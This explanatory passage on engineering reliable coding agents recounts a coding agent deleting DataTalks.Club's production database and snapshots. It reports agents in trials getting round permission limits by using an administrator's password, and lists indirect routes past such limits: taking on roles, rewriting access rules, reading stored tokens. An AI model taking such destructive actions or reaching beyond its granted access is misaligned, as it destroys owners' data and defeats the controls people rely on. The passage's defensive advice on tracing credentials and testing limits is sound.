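Kaya and colleagues describe how, in February 2026, a coding agent deleted DataTalks.Club's production database, hosted on AWS, along with its automated snapshots. The data was restored a day later from a snapshot that AWS's support team held internally. As at PocketOS, the data survived in a copy the agent could not reach, but DataTalks.Club had not arranged for that copy and could not restore it alone.

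In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) argues that no credential available to an agent should allow it to delete, rewrite or replace backups, or shorten how long the system keeps them. The agent can still use a read-only monitoring page to see when the last backup succeeded. Her direct evidence is two practitioners' accounts, but her reasoning doesn't depend on how common such incidents are.

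Jarmak warns that an agent whose own account lacks the delete permission might still reach the backups indirectly, by taking on an administrator's role, changing the access rules, reading a stored token or asking a more powerful program to act for it. In the database trials, some agents took such a route by using the administrator's password. An owner therefore has to trace every credential and service that the agent can reach, not just the tools it is supposed to use.

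The owner should then test the limits. Jarmak recommends attempting a forbidden action with the agent's ordinary credentials and confirming that the system refuses it. If the agent can receive extra permission for a specific job, the owner should check that the permission allows that job and nothing more destructive. For backups, the owner could try to delete a disposable test backup with the agent's credentials, then restore another with the separate recovery account. The owner should repeat these checks after any change to roles or tools, since a new tool with broad access could let the agent reach the backups.
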